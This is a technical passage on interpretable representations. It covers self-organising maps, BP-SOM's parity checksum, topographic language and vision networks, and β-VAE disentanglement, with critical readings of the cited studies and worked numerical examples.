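Kohonen and colleagues made a map of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* from 115,000 articles, parts of articles and other items. They described each text by how often each of 39,058 words appeared in it, giving more weight to words that appear in few texts. They then reduced each description to 1,000 numbers and trained a map of 12,096 units.

Clicking a unit brings up the titles of the texts assigned to it. The region labelled "shark" contains articles on sharks. A nearby region covers birds, and another unit has articles on insects and larvae. Articles on whales and dolphins are farther away, and those on whaling and harpoons lie beyond them. The training program arranged the texts this way without being given a list of subjects.

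The method used to shorten the word lists made the map's units harder to read. Each of the 1,000 resulting numbers was a random mixture of all the word counts, which roughly preserves the distances between texts but produces numbers a person can't interpret. The map was readable because of the articles attached to its units and the keywords that another program placed on it. Giving units the same format as the data helps only if people can read the data in that format.

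One way to label a map, if the inputs have known classes, is to give each unit the most common class among the inputs it matches best. If too few inputs match a unit, it can take the most common class among the inputs closest to its weights. Kohonen describes a map of 4,000 Reuters news documents, divided evenly between four subject categories. The categories occupied reasonably separate regions, and three of them each formed a single connected region, even though all four covered closely related topics.

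People can also name regions by hand, and regions without a name may be the most interesting ones. A map of 3,661 remnants of ancient viruses in human DNA reproduced known relationships but also contained a new group of sequences. For the Chandra map, Scaudo and colleagues took labels from an astronomical database, which had entries for 68% of the detections, but 3,141 detections had only the unhelpful label "X-ray source".

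People still use maps mainly for this kind of exploration. In *Queryable Self-Organizing Maps*, Martins (2026) stores a trained map in a database so that an analyst can retrieve the records in one region or along a boundary. *TaBIIC2* (2026) uses maps to help people build taxonomies interactively.

### What two dimensions leave out

Self-organising maps can't reduce the number of dimensions of most data "without loss of topographical information", although *parHSOM* (2026), a paper on training them faster for cybersecurity, says they do. If four articles all differ from one another by the same amount, three of them can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no point in the plane is as far from each corner as the corners are from one another. Any flat map of the four will therefore make some pairs look more alike than others.

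Scaudo and colleagues say that their map cannot preserve the full arrangement of the eleven-dimensional data. The best flat projection keeps 81.4% of the variance. They argue that two dimensions are still enough in practice, because two-dimensional layouts from another method, UMAP, scored above about 0.95 for preserving neighbours. Those scores test whether a good flat layout exists, but they don't measure how good the map itself is. They had also reduced the data to three or four dimensions before running UMAP.

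The UMAP scores were for *trustworthiness*, which falls when inputs that are neighbours on the map are not neighbours in the data, and *continuity*, which falls when neighbours in the data are separated on the map. Ubukata and colleagues measured both for maps of 16 by 16 units on 16 datasets. The average of the two scores for the batch version of Kohonen's method ranged from 0.914 to 0.994. The method usually scored much higher than a flat projection, but on the small Iris dataset of flower measurements it scored 0.980 and the projection scored 0.982.

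These are good scores, but close to a best case, because Ubukata and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise this same average. The scores also cover only the five nearest neighbours of each input, so a map could score well and still arrange whole regions misleadingly. When Ubukata and colleagues applied their improved method to MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, most digits had their own region but some overlapped noticeably. They suggest that a fixed two-dimensional grid cannot fully separate them.

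A third dimension would leave more room, but *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025) notes that three-dimensional maps are harder to read and need many more units.

### How distances on a map can mislead

The even spacing of units on the grid hides the uneven distances between their weights. Three consecutive units with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 look equally far apart, although the gap between the second pair of weights is seven times the first. The grid and its labels don't show these distances, so the usual remedy is a *U-matrix*, which colours each unit by the average distance between its weights and those of its neighbours. Clusters then appear as areas of small distances separated by ridges of large ones.

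Similar inputs can also end up far apart on the grid. The *topographic error* measures this as the share of inputs whose best and second-best units are not adjacent. It was 3.7% on the Chandra map, so few detections had this problem, but the grid does not show which ones.

A region's size is a poor guide to how common its contents are. Guérin and colleagues report that standard maps tend to give too many units to sparse parts of the data. Units at the edge also behave differently because they have fewer neighbours. In the three-unit example, the end units settled at 0.23 and 0.77 although the extreme inputs were 0.1 and 0.9, so each had to represent inputs beyond its weight. Edge units on the Chandra map matched about 41 detections each, compared with 21 elsewhere. Some researchers join opposite edges to remove the border, but Kohonen observes similar irregularities on such maps near the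 extremes of the data.

Some units look like examples of the inputs but resemble none of them. If the inputs are only 0.1 and 0.9, the middle unit of three receives no inputs of its own, and the batch rule sets its weight to 0.5, the average of its neighbours' inputs. Counting the inputs that match each unit will reveal such cases.

The investigator's choice of scale also determines which inputs count as similar. Scaudo and colleagues left their measures of X-ray "hardness" on a scale from −1 to 1 but compressed temperature to between 0 and 1. Hardness and the probability of variability account for nearly all of the two main directions of variation, and temperature for almost none. Some of this imbalance may reflect real differences between detections, but different scales would have produced a different map.

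### Why raw pixels make poor examples

Kohonen warns that raw images usually make unsuitable inputs, even though a unit that holds an image seems ideal for a person to inspect. Moving, rotating, resizing or relighting an object changes too many of its pixels.

In a row of five pixels, with black written as 1 and white as 0, a black stroke on the second pixel is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The same stroke moved one pixel to the right is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, while the distance from either stroke to a blank row is only 1. By this measure, a stroke is more like a blank row than like a copy of itself shifted by one pixel.

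A unit that matches both strokes equally often moves towards their average, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is a wide grey stroke that appears in neither picture. Objects in photographs vary much more, so their average could be an unrecognisable blur. Kohonen's solution is to describe images by features that change little when the object moves or the light changes. Somebody then has to choose those features or train another network to find them.

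### A map describes data but does not learn a task

Training a self-organising map uses no labels, so it does not push the map to separate inputs that a later task needs to distinguish. If edible and poisonous mushrooms differ in only one of twenty equally scaled measurements, that measurement contributes little to the distance between two mushrooms, and the map may well put both kinds in the same unit.

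Using a map for a task therefore requires an extra step with labels. The particle-physics paper *Applying self-organizing maps to nonresonant searches* (2026) trains maps on labelled events and describes how to use them on unlabelled ones. Scaudo and colleagues retrained their map for classification and applied it to 11,712 detections without a database label. It assigned a class to only 53% of them and left the rest unclassified, which is sensible where a region's labels are mixed or missing.

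Labels also let a map show how classes differ. For each class, *TabSOM* averages a feature's value over the units the class occupies, weighting each unit by how much of the class it holds. The difference between two classes' averages is the feature's importance. For example, if 80% of poisonous mushrooms are at units where a feature is 0.9 and the rest are at units where it is 0.1, their average is 0.74. If the edible ones have the opposite distribution, their average is 0.26, and the feature's importance is 0.48. This importance describes the training data and isn't a faithful explanation of a classifier's decisions. It would still be 0.48 if a classifier trained on the same data ignored the feature.

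(Classifiers can also compare inputs with stored examples as part of learning a task, as prototype networks do.)

### Putting an encoder before the map

One way around the pixel problem is to let a network learn the features. Fortuin, Hüser and colleagues (2018), in *SOM-VAE*, put a map in the middle of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input to a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input from that list. The map's units have weights in the compressed space. Training reduces four quantities together:

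- the error when the decoder reconstructs the input from the encoder's output;
- the error when it reconstructs the input from the best-matching unit's weights instead;
- the distance between the encoder's output and the best-matching unit;
- the distance between the encoder's output and the best-matching unit's neighbours on the grid.

The last term produces the map's order. It changes only the neighbours' weights and does not update the encoder, just as Kohonen's rule moves the units while the data stay fixed.

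Fortuin and colleagues compared several methods of sorting MNIST digits into 16 groups. They measured purity, the share of images that show the most common digit in their group, and normalised mutual information, which is 0 if group and digit are unrelated and 1 if they correspond perfectly.

| Method | Purity | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Standard map on pixels | 0.406 | 0.342 |
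| Map on pixels, trained by gradient descent | 0.653 | 0.519 |
| Ordinary clustering (k-means) on pixels | 0.690 | 0.541 |
| SOM-VAE | 0.731 | 0.594 |

SOM-VAE had the highest scores, but most of its gain in purity over the standard map came from changing how the map was trained rather than from adding the encoder. About three quarters of that gain also appears in the second row, where there is no encoder.

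Fortuin and colleagues also conclude that the map improved the grouping, because SOM-VAE beat an existing autoencoder without a map, which had a purity of 0.538. But they had also changed how the encoder learns. With the older training method, SOM-VAE scored 0.583 on MNIST, a difference smaller than the standard error of the 0.538. On pictures of clothing, that version did worse than the autoencoder without a map (0.556 against 0.611). In *DPSOM*, Manduchi, Hüser and colleagues (2019) also found that the map made little difference to the grouping. Its quality stayed about the same when they removed the term that orders the units in their model. The case for including a map is that people can read it, with little loss of accuracy in that experiment.

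Fortuin and colleagues trained a version of SOM-VAE on intensive-care records. This version also learned the probability of moving from one unit to another. They then coloured each unit by the average severity of its patients' later condition. The severe units formed compact regions, which they did not do in the two methods without a map. Of two patients who started at the same unit, one stayed among the low-severity units and left hospital in good health, while the other moved into a high-severity region and died.

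A doctor could follow such a path at a glance, but two chosen patients can only illustrate the method, not test it. Across all patients, the normalised mutual information between a patient's unit and the severity of their condition over the next six hours was 0.047, compared with 0.041 for k-means. This measure penalises having many groups, and there were 64, but a patient's place on the map still seems to be a weak predictor of what will happen to them.

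The encoder also removes part of what made the original map readable. A unit's weights are now a point in the compressed space, and a person can't interpret them until the decoder turns them into a picture. The encoder, which determines where an input lands on the map, is as hard to follow as any ordinary multilayer network.

Manduchi and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier paper, note that SOM-VAE works in practice as a standard autoencoder, although VAE stands for variational autoencoder, which encodes an input as a probability distribution instead of a point. They also found that existing map-based designs grouped images less well than deep clustering methods without maps. Their replacement gives each input a probability of belonging to each unit, and they report that it outperformed both kinds of method on images of digits and clothing.

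*Self-Supervised Clustering on Image-Subtracted Data with Deep-Embedded Self-Organizing Map* (2022), an astronomy paper, distinguishes two ways to combine an autoencoder with a self-organising map. One trains the autoencoder first and then fits a map to its output. The other trains both at once, so the encoder can also adapt to the map. Joint training needs to include the reconstruction error as well as the map's error, because an encoder trained only to be close to the map could match it perfectly by giving every input the same code.

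### Changes to the map itself

Much recent work modifies parts of the self-organising map. Guérin and colleagues describe maps that add, delete and move units during training, maps for categorical data, and a map on which users place landmarks to control the layout. They also stress that results depend heavily on the grid size, neighbourhood function and learning rate, and that a bad choice can produce an inaccurate map. In one study they cite, a neighbourhood function that stays constant out to a fixed radius produced better maps than the popular bell-shaped one.

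Ubukata and colleagues address the missing objective with a method whose updates never increase a single stated quantity. The method gives each input its own position, which can lie between units. It had the best neighbour-preservation score on nine of the 16 datasets and ranked significantly higher than the batch version of Kohonen's method, but not significantly higher than two other alternatives. It still learns only from the inputs, whereas if a map is placed inside a network that is learning a task, the correct answers can also affect what the units represent.

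## Multilayer networks with a map added to a hidden layer

A self-organising map can sort a network's hidden activations, rather than the raw data, while the network learns a task. Researchers in the Netherlands built such a network in the 1990s and called it BP-SOM. BP stands for backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error, and SOM for self-organising map. The map displays the hidden layer and also adds a second error, which training reduces along with the network's error on the task.

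### How the map changes the hidden layer

BP-SOM attaches one map to each hidden layer and trains the two together. As Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma explain in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance* (1999), this involves four steps:

1. Record the hidden activations for the training examples.
2. Train the map on them, so that each map unit stores a typical list of activations.
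3. After a number of rounds, label each map unit with the winning class among the examples that match it. If no class wins, the unit stays unlabelled.
4. When updating the network's weights, add to the usual error the difference between an example's hidden activations and those stored in the closest map unit with the correct label.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, and an example of class A gives them activations of 0.8 and 0.3. The map has three units:

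| Map unit | Stored activations | Label | Distance from the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.4 | B | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | A | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.8 | A | 0.78 |

Map unit 1 is the closest but has the wrong label, so the extra error comes from map unit 2. This error pushes the first activation up towards 0.9 and the second down towards 0.1. Map unit 3 is also labelled A but has no effect on this example. A class can therefore keep several patterns of activation, and the penalty only makes the activations within each pattern more similar.

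Weijters, van den Bosch and van den Herik (1998) report in *Interpretable neural networks with BP-SOM* that the activations of individual hidden units become restricted to a few discrete values. This should make a unit easier to describe, since an investigator can collect the inputs that produce each value instead of interpreting a continuous range.

The map also sorts the training examples into groups. *Interpreting Knowledge Representations in BP-SOM* (Weijters and van den Bosch, 1999) found that the examples at one map unit tend to share some attribute values as well as a class. For example, if every mushroom at a map unit is poisonous and has white gills and a ring, the group suggests the rule that mushrooms with white gills and a ring are poisonous. Such a rule describes the training examples at that unit, so someone still has to check whether the network follows it for new mushrooms.

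A more organized hidden layer may also need fewer units. In *Avoiding Overfitting with BP-SOM* (Weijters, van den Herik and colleagues, 1997), BP-SOM networks kept their accuracy on new examples after hidden units were removed, while networks trained in two more conventional ways did not. In *Behavioural aspects of combining backpropagation learning and self-organizing maps*, Weijters, van den Bosch and van den Herik (1997) also found they could remove more units from BP-SOM networks without loss, in experiments that drew on four benchmark tasks.

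### A comparison on dates and parity

The 1999 study used two tasks that were difficult for the networks of the time. One was to name the weekday of a given date. The other was 12-bit parity, which means determining whether a string of twelve zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The lamp network solved the two-bit version of parity.

Both tasks are *statistically neutral*, meaning that no single input makes any answer more likely. Knowing that a date falls on the 24th doesn't help predict its weekday, and knowing the first eleven bits of a string doesn't help predict its parity. A network therefore can't rely on correlations between single inputs and the answer, and has to combine inputs in an intermediate step.

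Dennis Norris argued in 1989 that a person must supply this step for dates. His single network learned its training dates but failed on new ones. He then divided the problem into three parts and trained a network on each, and together they got over 90% of new dates right. Nearly all the errors were in January and February of leap years.

Weijters and colleagues tested whether one hidden layer could learn an intermediate step on its own. They compared plain backpropagation, backpropagation with *weight decay* (which keeps weights small) and BP-SOM.

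| | Dates | 12-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,653 | 1,000 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hidden units with plain backpropagation | 12 | 20 |
| Hidden units with weight decay or BP-SOM | 25 | 20 |
| Map units in BP-SOM | 12 × 12 | 7 × 7 |
| Runs per method | 10 | 10 |

The dates ran from 1950 to 1999, and the training examples covered a fifth of them. The ten runs used two random selections of dates, with five sets of starting weights for each. All three methods used early stopping, which ends training when performance on a separate validation set stops improving.

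Plain backpropagation gave the wrong weekday for 28.8% of test dates and 20.8% of training dates. Guessing would be wrong about 86% of the time, so the network had learned a lot about the task, but not the rule. Weight decay and BP-SOM both made far fewer errors. BP-SOM did significantly better than weight decay on test dates, and better than the average human date calculator in Norris's study.

Weight decay alone was enough to roughly match Norris's three-part network, which undermines his claim that a person must divide up the task. Weijters and colleagues gave plain backpropagation 12 hidden units because that worked best in pilot runs. This is fair to that method, but BP-SOM had 25 hidden units, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the larger hidden layer. The comparison between weight decay and BP-SOM doesn't have this problem.

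On parity, where all three methods had 20 hidden units, BP-SOM significantly outperformed the other two, with an average test error of 6.2%. Nine of its ten runs had an error of about 1%, but the tenth did no better than guessing and raised the average. The experiments used small networks and 1990s training methods, so we can't tell from them how a map would compare with current methods.

### The checksum in the parity network

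To work out how a successful network computed parity, Weijters and colleagues then listed the training strings that matched each map unit. The strings for each unit were either all odd or all even, but the researchers could see no other common feature.

The weights explained the groups. All the weights from a given input to the hidden units had the same sign, so each input had a single sign of its own. Inputs 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 were negative and the other six were positive. If each one in the string counts as +1 or -1 according to its position, the total is a *checksum*. One of the strings they list is 011110110100:

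| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | - | - | - | + | + | + | - | - | - | + | + | + |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution | 0 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | -1 | -1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to -1. The other strings listed for the same map unit also have a checksum of -1, although one of them has nine ones and this string has seven. Strings at a second map unit all have a checksum of -2, and those at a third have 0. Weijters and colleagues report the same regularity at the remaining map units.

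The checksum always has the right parity. Let p be the number of ones in positive positions and m the number in negative positions:

number of ones = p + m

checksum = p - m

difference = 2m

The difference is even, so the checksum is odd exactly when the number of ones is odd. In the example, p is 3 and m is 4, which gives seven ones and a checksum of -1. The argument doesn't depend on which positions are negative, so any of the 4,096 sign patterns would work. Another run could well produce a different pattern, just as the lamp network had more than one good hidden layer.

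This is a real step towards following a computation from unit to unit, and nobody had programmed the network to compute a checksum. But the checksum explains only part of the computation, because the network still has to alternate between "even" and "odd" as the checksum rises through its 13 possible values, from -6 to 6. It could do so if different hidden units switched on at different checksums and their output weights alternated in sign, but Weijters and colleagues do not report whether it works this way.

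The reading is also approximate, because it uses the signs of the weights and ignores their sizes. If all the input weights to a hidden unit had the same size, that unit's total would depend only on the checksum. With unequal weights, two strings with the same checksum could produce somewhat different activations. An intervention would have tested the reading more directly, for example by replacing the hidden activations for one string with those for another string with the same checksum and checking whether the answer changes.

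Weijters and van den Bosch found similar checksums in networks that learned M-of-N tasks, in which the answer depends on whether M of N conditions hold. The finding is therefore not unique to parity, but a person would solve M-of-N tasks by counting, as with parity.

### The date network remained unexplained

Weijters and colleagues found no explanation of the date network as simple as the one for the parity network, either in its weights or in the groupings on its map. The date network performed well, and its training also encouraged hidden activations to form tight groups, but the researchers could not say what the groups meant.

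The task does have a simple solution. One way to find a weekday is to give each month and each year a number, add them to the day of the month, and take the remainder after dividing by seven. For 24 October 1997, October's number is 0 and the year's is 2, so the total is 26 and the remainder is 5. Counting from Sunday as 0, this is Friday. January and February dates need a correction in leap years, and Norris's networks made most of their mistakes on those dates.

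The BP-SOM network may or may not have used something like this. The method that worked for parity would probably have missed it, because the signs of the weights can't show whether a month's number is 2 or 5. Parity was easier because the investigators needed to recover only one sign for each input and already knew that counting would solve the task. The map can group hidden activations, but a person still has to guess what each group represents and check the guess.

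### Giving the hidden units positions

More recent designs, called *topographic* networks, arrange the hidden units on a grid, and training encourages neighbouring units to respond similarly. Each location on the grid represents one unit, whereas a location on BP-SOM's map represents a group of inputs that produce similar hidden activations. Researchers build topographic networks mainly to model the brain, where neighbouring cells often respond to similar things.

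One approach compares the units' activations. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a transformer language model whose attention and feed-forward layers each output 784 numbers, which they arranged on a grid of 28 by 28. For pairs of units in the same layer, they calculate r, the correlation between the two units' activations, and d, which is 1 divided by the distance between the units. The layer's penalty is then:

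spatial penalty = ½ × (1 - correlation between r and d)

In a row of three units, the two adjacent pairs have d = 1 and the pair at the ends has d = 0.5. If the activation correlations r are 0.6 for the adjacent pairs and 0.2 for the end pair, r rises exactly with d and the penalty is 0. If those two values are swapped, the penalty is 1, the maximum. Training minimises the usual next-token error plus 2.5 times the penalty for each layer.

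To save computation, the program calculates the penalty in five randomly chosen neighbourhoods of each layer at a time. Rathi and colleagues also shuffled the positions separately for each layer. Otherwise, the network could reduce its penalty by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, apply a penalty to the weights instead. For each input to a layer, they treat the weights from that input to all the units as a picture on the grid. They blur the picture and calculate its cosine similarity with the original, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern. The penalty is smaller when the similarity is higher, and a number called tau sets the penalty's strength.

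A simplified version with six units in a row shows the effect. Let blurring replace each block of three weights with its average:

| Weights | Blurred weights | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1 | 1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1 | 1 |
| 1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, -0.33, -0.33, -0.33 | 0.33 |

Both rows contain the same six weights in a different order. Reordering units doesn't change a network's output, so the score could improve from 0.33 to 1 without any unit changing what it responds to. This is a basic limit on how much a unit's position can help with interpretation. The penalty encourages neighbouring units to be alike, but not to have simple meanings. If one unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, a neighbour that responds to the same three things fully satisfies the penalty.

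In practice, training does more than rearrange the units. Deb and colleagues measured *effective dimensionality*, roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activations vary. For example, it is 4 if activations vary equally along four directions and 1 if they vary along only one. Smoother networks had lower effective dimensionality among both image and language models, but the relationship with accuracy was not significant.

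Neighbouring units also became partly redundant. Deb and colleagues shrank the grids in the topographic layers of a language model by 80%, which reduced the whole model from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million. They report that the shrunken models still performed well, particularly the most strongly topographic ones. Ablating a single unit in such a network may change little, because its neighbours have nearly the same function. Ablating a whole region would make more sense.

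*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) restricts the connections in the attention layers rather than adding a penalty. In ordinary attention, each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. To calculate how much weight one token gives another, the network multiplies each number in the first token's query by the number at the same position in the second token's key, then adds the products. Topoformer arranges both lists on grids and multiplies each number in the key by the sum of the query numbers around the same position. This encourages nearby query units to behave alike. A second restriction, which connects each unit in the attention layer's output only to nearby units in the layer before it, does the same for other parts of the layer.

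### What the positions cost

Topographic networks usually predict somewhat less well than ordinary ones. For the two language designs, the results were:

| Network | Measure | Ordinary version | Topographic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Next-token error (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP, a grammar test | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE, a set of language tasks | 0.65 | 0.68 |
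| One-layer Topoformer | Accuracy on film reviews | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Topoformer-BERT, 16 layers | GLUE | 76.9 | 75.31 |

Rathi and colleagues say that TopoLM's spatial organisation barely reduces performance, which seems to understate the loss. TopoLM's higher next-token error means that it typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than the ordinary model does. On BLiMP, a model has to pick the acceptable sentence from two, so guessing scores 0.5, and TopoLM loses about a fifth of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. TopoLM did better than the ordinary model on GLUE, perhaps because the penalty discourages overfitting when the model has little data to learn from.

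Most of the one-layer Topoformer's drop in accuracy came from the second restriction, which lowered it from 0.81, with the change to queries alone, to 0.75. The larger Topoformer also used only one attention calculation, or head, in each layer, because separate heads would have broken up the map. An ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1 on GLUE, so the full drop is closer to three points than to the 1.6 in the table.

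Deb and colleagues compared two topographic image networks, a TopoNet and the earlier TDANN, with topography imposed at similar places in both. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell by 3% for the TopoNet and 6% for TDANN, compared with an ordinary version of each. The comparison is approximate because the two had different training tasks. With tau at 50, the highest value tested, accuracy fell by 25%. A mildly topographic ResNet-50 performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller network.

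These differences complicate any claim that a topographic network is easier to interpret than an ordinary one. The two are the same size, but the ordinary network has a lower error, so they are not matched on loss.

### What the clusters mean

Researchers usually interpret a topographic network by choosing two kinds of input and colouring each unit by which kind activates it more. Deb and colleagues did this for an image network and found regions that preferred faces, bodies or scenes. Preferences for faces and bodies largely overlapped, with a similarity of 0.79, while preferences for faces and scenes tended to be opposed, with a similarity of -0.41. This arrangement resembles the one in the human visual system.

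In a language model, the units clustered differently, by how far back in the text earlier words still affected them. Units in one kind of cluster were affected only by recent words, and units in another by words further back. A third kind fitted neither description, so the map showed that its units were similar but not what they do.

Rathi and colleagues looked for clusters of units that prefer verbs or nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 1 if neighbouring units have similar preferences and near 0 if position and preference are unrelated. Moran's I was 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.11 for the ordinary model. It was 0.80 with concrete nouns and verbs, but 0.23 with abstract ones. "Verb region" would therefore be too broad a name for a cluster, though a test using only concrete words would not have shown this.

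Some of the published scores are higher because Rathi and colleagues also blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many cells. Blurring raised TopoLM's score from 0.48 to 0.81 and the ordinary model's from 0.11 to 0.60, so the unblurred scores are a better guide to the network's own structure.

Even an unblurred score measures only how smoothly preferences vary across the grid, and weak preferences can vary smoothly while revealing almost nothing about what the units do. When Rathi and colleagues tested Topoformer-BERT on the same verbs and nouns, its Moran's I was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's. But only about 11% of its units had a statistically significant preference for either category, and the researchers concluded that its clusters did not correspond to verbs and nouns. They suggest this was partly because the stimuli were only one or two words long, while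 Topoformer has maps only in its attention layers, which mainly relate tokens to one another.

Topoformer did better with whole sentences. Binhuraib and colleagues used eight sets of 76 sentences, each set contrasting two types of sentence. Differences in meaning, such as living versus non-living subjects or concrete versus abstract content, produced clear regions, while differences in grammar produced only weak patterns.

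Average activity across the grid was nearly the same for sentences about living things and sentences about objects. The colours on the preference map showed small deviations from this common pattern, not one region active for living things and another for objects. The ordinary model's activity also differed only slightly between the two kinds of sentence, and Topoformer added a way to see the differences in two dimensions.

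Deb and colleagues conclude that topography can improve interpretability, but their experiments measured accuracy, efficiency and resemblance to the brain. Researchers could test interpretability directly by having people or a language model name units or regions in topographic and ordinary networks with the same error, then scoring the names on new inputs.

Binhuraib and colleagues are more cautious. They write that interpretability is "far from solved", that a unit can still help represent several distinct concepts, and that the dimensions along which Topoformer's map is organised "were not easily interpreted". They suggest combining topography with methods that extract single-meaning features, or with training that encourages a network to represent different properties of its input separately.

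## Autoencoders that separate factors of variation

A picture of a ball on a lawn depends on a few *factors of variation*, which are properties that can change separately, such as the ball's position, its size and the brightness of the sky. Topographic networks place similar units side by side, but each unit can still mix several properties. Another line of work tries to give each factor its own unit, usually without labels. If this succeeds, the representation is called *disentangled*. Most of this work uses autoencoders, in which an encoder passes a short list of numbers to a decoder. The units that hold these numbers are called *latent units*.

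### The objective, term by term

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which processes an image in three steps:

1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent unit.
2. The program draws each unit's value at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. The decoder reconstructs the image from these values.

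Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable number, β, to the training objective. Training maximises:

objective = log probability of the image, given the drawn values − β × (sum of the units' penalties)

penalty for one unit = ½ × (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The first term is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The penalty measures how far a unit's distribution is from the *prior*, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

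| μ | σ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 |

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has no penalty, but its value is pure noise. To encode the ball's position, a unit needs a mean that varies with position and a σ small enough for the decoder to tell nearby positions apart. Both raise the penalty, so using the unit improves the overall objective only if it improves the first term by more than β times its penalty.

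Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to separate the factors for two reasons. It limits how much information the latent units can carry, which favours an efficient description of the image. It also favours independent units, because the units are independent in the prior. If position and size vary independently in the data, using one unit for each would give an efficient description with independent units. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) develops the first reason. When capacity is limited, the network should use it for the factor that most improves the reconstruction, so raising the capacity gradually could let the network learn one factor at a time.

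### Shapes, chairs and faces

Higgins and colleagues tested this on 737,280 small black-and-white images of a heart, an oval or a square, with every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. With ten latent units and β = 4, two units encoded the two positions, one encoded size and two encoded rotation. A square looks the same after every quarter turn, and the rotation units went through their values four times per full turn for that shape. Higgins and colleagues list no unit for shape. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a precursor, reports that the remaining five units stayed at the prior, and that a network with β = 0 mixed the factors.

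To score the separation, they chose a factor, such as size, and made pairs of images that matched on that factor but differed at random in everything else. They averaged how much each latent unit differed within the pairs, then used a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from these averages.

| Representation | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100 |
| DC-IGN, trained with some labels | 99.3 |
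| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23 |
| Principal components of the pixels | 84.9 |
| InfoGAN, trained without labels | 73.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58 |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 |

The β-VAE scores much higher than the ordinary VAE, but a model can get a perfect score without fully separating the factors. Suppose one unit computes 0.8 × position + 0.6 × size and another computes 0.8 × size − 0.6 × position. Among pairs with the same position, the second unit's value always differs more than the first's, and among pairs with the same size, the first unit's value differs more. The classifier can therefore always identify which factor a pair shares, even though both units mix position and size.

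For more complicated images, the evidence is pictures in which one latent unit varies while the others stay fixed. On images of chairs, the β-VAE had separate units for viewing angle, width and leg style, and its decoder could draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that did not exist in the data. On photographs of celebrities, it separated viewing angle, emotion and hair style, while the ordinary VAE mixed viewing angle with emotion, glasses and gender. But another β-VAE unit changed both age and gender, turning an elderly man into a younger woman, perhaps because the two factors varied together in the photographs.

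A larger β also makes reconstructions blurrier, and factors that change only a few pixels can disappear. If β is too high, the latent units have too little capacity for all the factors and mix them again. The best value varies widely between datasets. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the shapes, 5 for the chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for the celebrities. They recommend choosing β using some labels or, if there are none, by looking at how each unit changes the picture.

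### A rotation that leaves the images unchanged

Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that independent units need not match the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that it is impossible to tell from the images alone which independent units match the factors.

Let a be the ball's position and b its size, and suppose they are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. One model has a unit for a and a unit for b. A second model rotates these axes by 45 degrees:

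u = (a + b)/√2

v = (b − a)/√2

| Picture | a, b | u, v |
|---|---|---|
| Average ball | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ball moved right | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Ball enlarged | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

Changing only the position changes both u and v, so the second model mixes the factors completely. But u and v have the same distribution as a and b:

variance of u = variance of v = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

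covariance of u and v = (variance of b − variance of a)/2 = 0

The variables u and v are jointly normal with mean 0 and zero covariance, so they are independent. The second model's decoder can recover a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, then draw the same ball as the first model's decoder. The two models therefore produce each picture with the same probability, and no number of unlabelled pictures can distinguish them.

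The general theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, even if they are not normal. The proof converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution, rotates the values, and converts back. For example, a ball at the 84th percentile for position and the 50th for size becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71) after rotation, and finally the 76th and 24th percentiles. There are infinitely many suitable rotations. The prior rules out many of the changes of basis that an ordinary network allows. For instance, the sum a + b doesn't fit the prior because its variance is 2 instead of 1. Rotations do fit because the prior is the same in every direction.

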